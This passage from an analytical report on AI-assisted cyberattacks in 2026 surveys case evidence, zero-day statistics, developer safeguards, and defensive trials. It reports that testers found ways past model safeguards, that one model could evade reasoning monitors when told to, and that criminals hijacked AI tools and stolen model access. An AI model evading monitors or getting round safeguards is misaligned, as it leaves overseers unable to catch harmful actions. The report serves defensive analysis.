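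On that reading, exploit_agent is an unattended agent, at least up to the point of entry. Choosing a target beforehand doesn't make an agent supervised, because a person always chooses the goal. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, made decisions in the middle of each attack. Anthropic nevertheless called that campaign the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", where "largely" allows for those decisions.

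#### The companies' interests

The companies that report these attacks also sell products. Google's announcement of the November report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes Google AI Threat Defense, which uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. Symantec and TrendAI sell security software. Anthropic's position is more mixed. Admitting that spies used its model is embarrassing, but the story also advertises the model's abilities, and the GTG-1002 report recommends AI for defence.

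These interests are a reason to be careful with framing such as "first" and "era", but less of a reason to doubt that the servers, logs and stolen data exist. Google made stronger statements over the year as its evidence improved, and a company that simply wanted to alarm its customers would have had little reason to wait. Hultquist also played down the novelty of the methods, saying that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

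### What the number of zero-days can't show

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. Otto reports an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. The rise coincided with much better AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

The jump in August is probably not just chance. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 a month, we would expect a month with 22 or more only about once in 37 years. Zero-days often come in batches, because one group may use several together, so high months should be more common than that, but August was still unusual.

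But we can't tell from the count who or what found each flaw. If AI found all 14 zero-days above the 2025 average, its share would be 64% (14 ÷ 22). If the increase came from something else, such as more activity by a few spy agencies, AI's share could be zero. It could also be above 64%, because attackers may now use AI to find flaws they would previously have found by hand.

The number also depends on detection. An exploited zero-day enters the count only when somebody notices it, and defenders have better AI too. If they noticed twice the share of these attacks that they did before, the count would double even if attackers changed nothing.

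Investigators may be unable to tell whether AI was involved even when they have the exploit. In the May case, the criminals had left a model's explanatory comments in the code, but a more careful group could delete such comments.

The count of exploited zero-days misses some AI-driven attacks. Exploit_agent targeted flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, which aren't zero-days. GTG-10007 tested zero-days in its own laboratory, but those don't count as exploited until someone uses them on a victim. The number of exploits in circulation is no better as a measure. After the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were probably AI-generated, and most didn't work.

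Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities. That is plausible, given what models can do in tests. But to estimate how much AI contributes, researchers would need to know how attackers found a representative sample of the flaws, and attackers rarely reveal their methods.

### When the AI belongs to the victim

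An attack can involve AI without the attacker having an agent. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to a Futurism article on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The tool was one of Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A company's AI tool may have legitimate access to valuable systems, and an intruder who takes control of it can use that access, much as with an employee's account. The theft is therefore evidence about the risk of giving AI tools such access, but only weak evidence about how well agents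 can break in. Including it in a total of "losses from AI attacks" would be misleading.

Criminals also steal access to AI models to use in further attacks. Anthropic reports that a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's access to Claude for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access. Another Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, but failed.

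Stolen access makes the record of misuse less reliable because the activity appears under an innocent customer's name. Google suspects that one Chinese-linked group installed open-weight models in cloud systems it had broken into. Developers can't record such use, so it is probably underreported.

### The cases compared

The table orders the main cases from least to most automated. The most detailed evidence of large thefts comes from cases where people supervised the agents. For several of the more automated systems, investigators have the attacker's software or instructions but no count of successful break-ins, though Cairn is the main exception.

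| Degree of automation | Case | Known result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' use of AI unclear; victim's AI tool hijacked | Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion stolen | Binance's investigation and the FBI |
| AI helped prepare the attack | Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | No known victims | Style of the code and type of flaw, according to Google |
| AI assistant | Second attacker in Japan, August–September 2026 | Records, credentials and email stolen | Exposed server, according to The Hacker News |
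| Supervised agent | GTG-1002, September 2025 | A handful of about 30 targets breached | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| Supervised agent | GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | Mail taken from at least eight organisations | Anthropic's investigation |
| Supervised agents | ShinyHunters affiliates, reported September 2026 | Data taken from about 200 customers of one provider | Anthropic's investigation |
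| Person broke in, then agents worked alone | Credential theft, reported September 2026 | Thousands of credentials stolen in under six hours | Mandiant's investigation, according to SiliconANGLE |
| Automated workflow; human role unclear | CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | At least 19 organisations tested; number breached unknown | Exposed server, according to The Hacker News |
| Designed to run unattended | Symantec's captured agent, summer 2026 | No attack observed | Instructions sent to a honeypot, according to Poireault |
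| Apparently unattended after launch | Cairn, from September 2026 | Over 100 companies breached; more than 1,200 sites tried | A researcher's observation, according to Claims Journal |
| Unattended as far as entry | exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Break-ins reported; number undisclosed | Exposed server with victims' data, according to Otto |
| Unattended throughout | JadePuffer, July 2026 | A ransomware operation | Account by Happe and colleagues |

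## How much do safeguards and defences hold back?

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in an AISI test with its cyber safeguards disabled, so a criminal who wants to break into a wholesaler can't simply use that version. The criminal has to get the safeguarded model to help without losing the account, then get through a network that someone may be monitoring.

Safeguards alone can make a very large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, compares Astra's default behaviour with its behaviour under Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access for vetted security professionals. The underlying ability is the same in both cases, but on tasks that asked for an exploit to prove that a vulnerability was real, Astra completed 2.4% by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

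### The layers a developer controls

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's misuse tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models wrote the test prompts to get past the refusals of earlier OpenAI models, so the figures don't show how often either model would refuse ordinary malicious requests, and the comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra probably didn't just learn to recognise the test.

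Refusals can also annoy users without stopping them, as happened with many of RAND's participants. Developers therefore add monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. In OpenAI's system, a fast program checks whether a conversation is about hacking. If it is, a slower model judges whether the response breaks the rules and can block it. OpenAI also looks at an account's behaviour over time, since a pattern of requests may reveal more than any single one. It may give a suspicious account a stricter version of the model, cut off its access to advanced hacking abilities or ban it.

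A separate monitor checks for agents that go beyond what their user asked for, partly by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what this reasoning reveals, and could evade such monitors when told to. This matters more for catching agents that exceed their user's request than for catching criminals, because a criminal's requests are themselves evidence.

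Monitoring also blocks some legitimate work, because defenders need to write exploits too. Vetted access is meant to solve this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the Daybreak Blue tier removes the system-level filters for work such as investigating incidents and managing vulnerabilities, and the Daybreak Red tier gives access to a specialised model that refuses less. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking tasks. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google also restrict their most capable hacking configurations to separate access tiers.

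Vetting the customer doesn't help if a criminal takes over the customer's account, as a ShinyHunters affiliate did with one victim's access to Claude. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security.

Testers have found ways past the safeguards of leading models, including Astra's. OpenAI says it has since acted on those found in Astra. Four outside companies that tested Astra's safeguards found no failures that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These tests are reassuring about known methods, but they can't show how long the safeguards will hold against a determined group with months to work on them.

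#### Removing attack material from training

A developer can also try to make the model itself less capable. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between models (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

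K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's cyber ranges, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning, as Luo and colleagues' results also suggest. A developer could remove more, but that might make the model worse at ordinary programming.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities require which safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

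On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it.

Much of the case rests on tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. The experts supervised the model but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack against a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to take control of it within 12 hours.

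The first condition refers to "many" systems, but these tests cover one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. So OpenAI had to use some judgement. Its decision looks reasonable, especially now that AISI has seen Astra take over a hardened network when given only the objective, which is close to the second condition.

The rating affected OpenAI's own work before it affected customers. In August, the company paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. It strengthened the protection of saved copies of the model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. It also delayed parts of the release.

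OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI at first limited the model to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers got access to its advanced hacking abilities first, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release, on the advice of an internal safety group. The company therefore judges the safety of a release it earns money from, although outside organisations test some of the safeguards.

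### Why these limits don't bind open-weight models

Monitoring, account bans and vetted access work only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can run an open-weight model privately, where the developer can't monitor conversations or ban accounts. Trained refusals and the removal of attack material still apply after the model is released, but users can train the refusals away, and removing attack material lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking score by less than ten points.

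Limits on hosted models are still useful because they give defenders time. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and defenders with vetted access can use those months to find and fix flaws. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, similarly argued that other developers were already building systems comparable to Claude Mythos and that the capability was likely to spread.

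### Can defenders notice an agent?

Agents make many failed attempts, which a well-monitored network can detect. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff let models attack a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

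AISI doesn't say how much of the activity the better system caught, or whether it caught the agent before the agent reached any data. But the exercise suggests that how easily an agent is noticed depends on the target's monitoring. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the victims of Anthropic's test agents apparently didn't notice them.

Stealth seems to be improving more slowly than other skills, since Astra did hardly better than Sol on Irregular's evasion tests. But attackers can make their activity harder to detect in other ways. In the credential theft that Google described in September, for example, the attackers ran their agents inside the victim's own cloud systems.

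An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it quickly, and at Hugging Face the weekend seems to have slowed the response.

### How quickly do attackers use a new flaw?

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its mass exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. In one case, attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software within about 48 hours of disclosure. These figures predate exploit_agent, which automated this work.

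The report recommends blocking attempts to exploit a new flaw within 24 hours, for example with a filter in front of the affected website, and installing the full fix within 72 hours. In the 48-hour case, a company that met only the 72-hour target would have been exposed for about a day.

Weak or missing passwords accounted for 47.1% of the break-ins that Google Cloud recorded among its customers in the first half of 2025, and flaws in third-party software accounted for 2.9%. In the second half, the share from passwords fell to 27.2% and the share from software flaws rose to 44.5%. Google Cloud thinks its stronger default settings may have pushed attackers towards software flaws.

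Yet the same report's figures are almost the opposite for cases that Google's Mandiant investigators handled across all the major cloud services. Stolen or misused identities were involved in 83% of those cases, and attackers got in through a software vulnerability in only 2%. The two sets probably differ because automated attackers, such as those installing mining software, try every exposed server, while companies mostly call in investigators for serious thefts. A company that only speeds up its patching, or only improves its logins, would therefore leave attackers another common way in.

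#### What patching, separation and strong login stop

Installing a fix for a flaw stops attackers who depend on it, however capable their agents are, so it would have protected a website from exploit_agent. But it does nothing against a zero-day. Software makers also have to keep up with the flaws AI finds, which leaves their customers with more fixes to install. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC warns organisations to get ready for fixes to decades of neglected problems.

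Separating a network into parts limits what an intruder can reach once inside. At the wholesaler, a hacked ordering site would no longer give direct access to the payroll. Google Cloud also recommends controls that stop data from leaving even if an intruder can run code. Separation didn't stop either Astra model on Zero Energy, so it isn't enough against the best models when nobody is watching. But every extra step slows the attacker and creates another chance of detection.

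Passkeys and hardware security keys stop password guessing and most fake login pages. They are less useful once someone has logged in and given another service permission to use the account. In 21% of Mandiant's cases, the attacker got in through a trusted outside company, sometimes by stealing the tokens that grant such permission. Companies can limit the damage by giving each token access only to the data the service needs.

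### Defenders try the same models

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which teams from across the UK government used leading models to search the government's public code for vulnerabilities. The teams met weekly and built their own tools. One team put each code repository through six AI stages that challenged one another's conclusions, and then a person checked every line of the result. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and then had a model investigate the results.

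In a month, nine organisations identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each. Some would have let an attacker bypass a login, read data or run code on a government system. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 leaves out staff time, which was probably the larger cost. The 407 findings include some that the teams already knew about and had protected against. The trial didn't compare the models with the same staff using ordinary tools, so it doesn't show how many weaknesses the government would have missed without AI. However, the models could follow a weakness from one service to another, which the centre says traditional scanners can't do.

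The centre concluded that how teams used the models mattered more than which model they chose. The main bottleneck was staff, who could not check possible weaknesses nearly as fast as agents reported them and still had to fix the real ones.

AISI had a similar experience when it searched its own platform. Staff tried three methods. The first, a coding agent that read the source code, was the easiest to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but many were exaggerated or wrong. It also took the most staff time, because only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which warnings mattered.

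In the other two methods, an agent attacked the copy of the platform, either on its own or with a security researcher directing it and approving each action. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access. Both methods uncovered a flaw that let one user reach other users' work and data through a five-step attack. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and model costs for the whole exercise were less than £1,000.

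AISI fixed the flaw. A working attack is much easier to check than a written warning, which may explain why these two methods gave more useful results. But they take more preparation, and most companies can't safely let an agent attack the systems their customers are using.

### The NCSC's December statement

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, and the NCSC responded the same day in a blog post by Peter Haigh. The agency called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It told organisations to put fewer systems on the open internet and install fixes within hours.

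fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that, in the NCSC's view, a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. It notes that none of the agency's advice is new, only the speed at which the NCSC wants organisations to follow it.

That fits the evidence from real attacks, which mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. But installing fixes within hours is hard for a company with eighty employees. Such a company would have to rely on automatic updates, or on cloud services whose providers install the fixes, and accept that an update will occasionally break something.

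### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

NCSC officials have emphasised different sides of this question. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, thinks attacking suits automation better than defending. Chismon argues that an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit worked, while a defender often can't tell whether a change made the network safer. Defenders also have to work on live systems, where a bad fix can shut down the business as thoroughly as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

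The defensive trials support part of this argument. In both, people had to check the models' findings, and in the government trial they couldn't keep up. An attacker can skip most of that work by trying the exploit. The Cairn campaign, for example, cost about $50 per breached company.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, is more hopeful. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* reports him saying that advanced AI tools could be a major boost for security if they are themselves secured. The best reason to agree is that defenders can look for flaws first. They have the source code, can check a program before releasing it, and can get vetted access to models that criminals can't easily use. A single fix also protects everyone who installs it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect intruders and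 automate the response.

This view had some support in September. Martin reports that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was before the Cairn campaign began and Google reported exploit_agent, and unnoticed attacks wouldn't have been counted.

Defenders can find and fix many flaws and still be in danger. Suppose a company's systems have 20 flaws that would each let an intruder in, and an attacker's agent has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. If the company fixes 18 of them, the attacker still has a 75% chance of finding at least one of the other two (1 − 0.5²). The company has to fix nearly all of them before the risk falls much. After that, the attacker's agent has little left to find until new software brings new flaws.

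The outcome depends more on how quickly defenders develop and install fixes for the flaws they find than on who has the better model. This probably favours attackers at first, particularly against companies that update slowly. Large software makers and well-staffed organisations have more to gain, because they can search their own code and act on the results. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that years of underinvestment had left many British organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses, and that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure could come within two years.

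AI may eventually speed up fixes too. Chismon says that, for now, organisations can't rely on agents to defend them and should keep improving their security "the traditional way".
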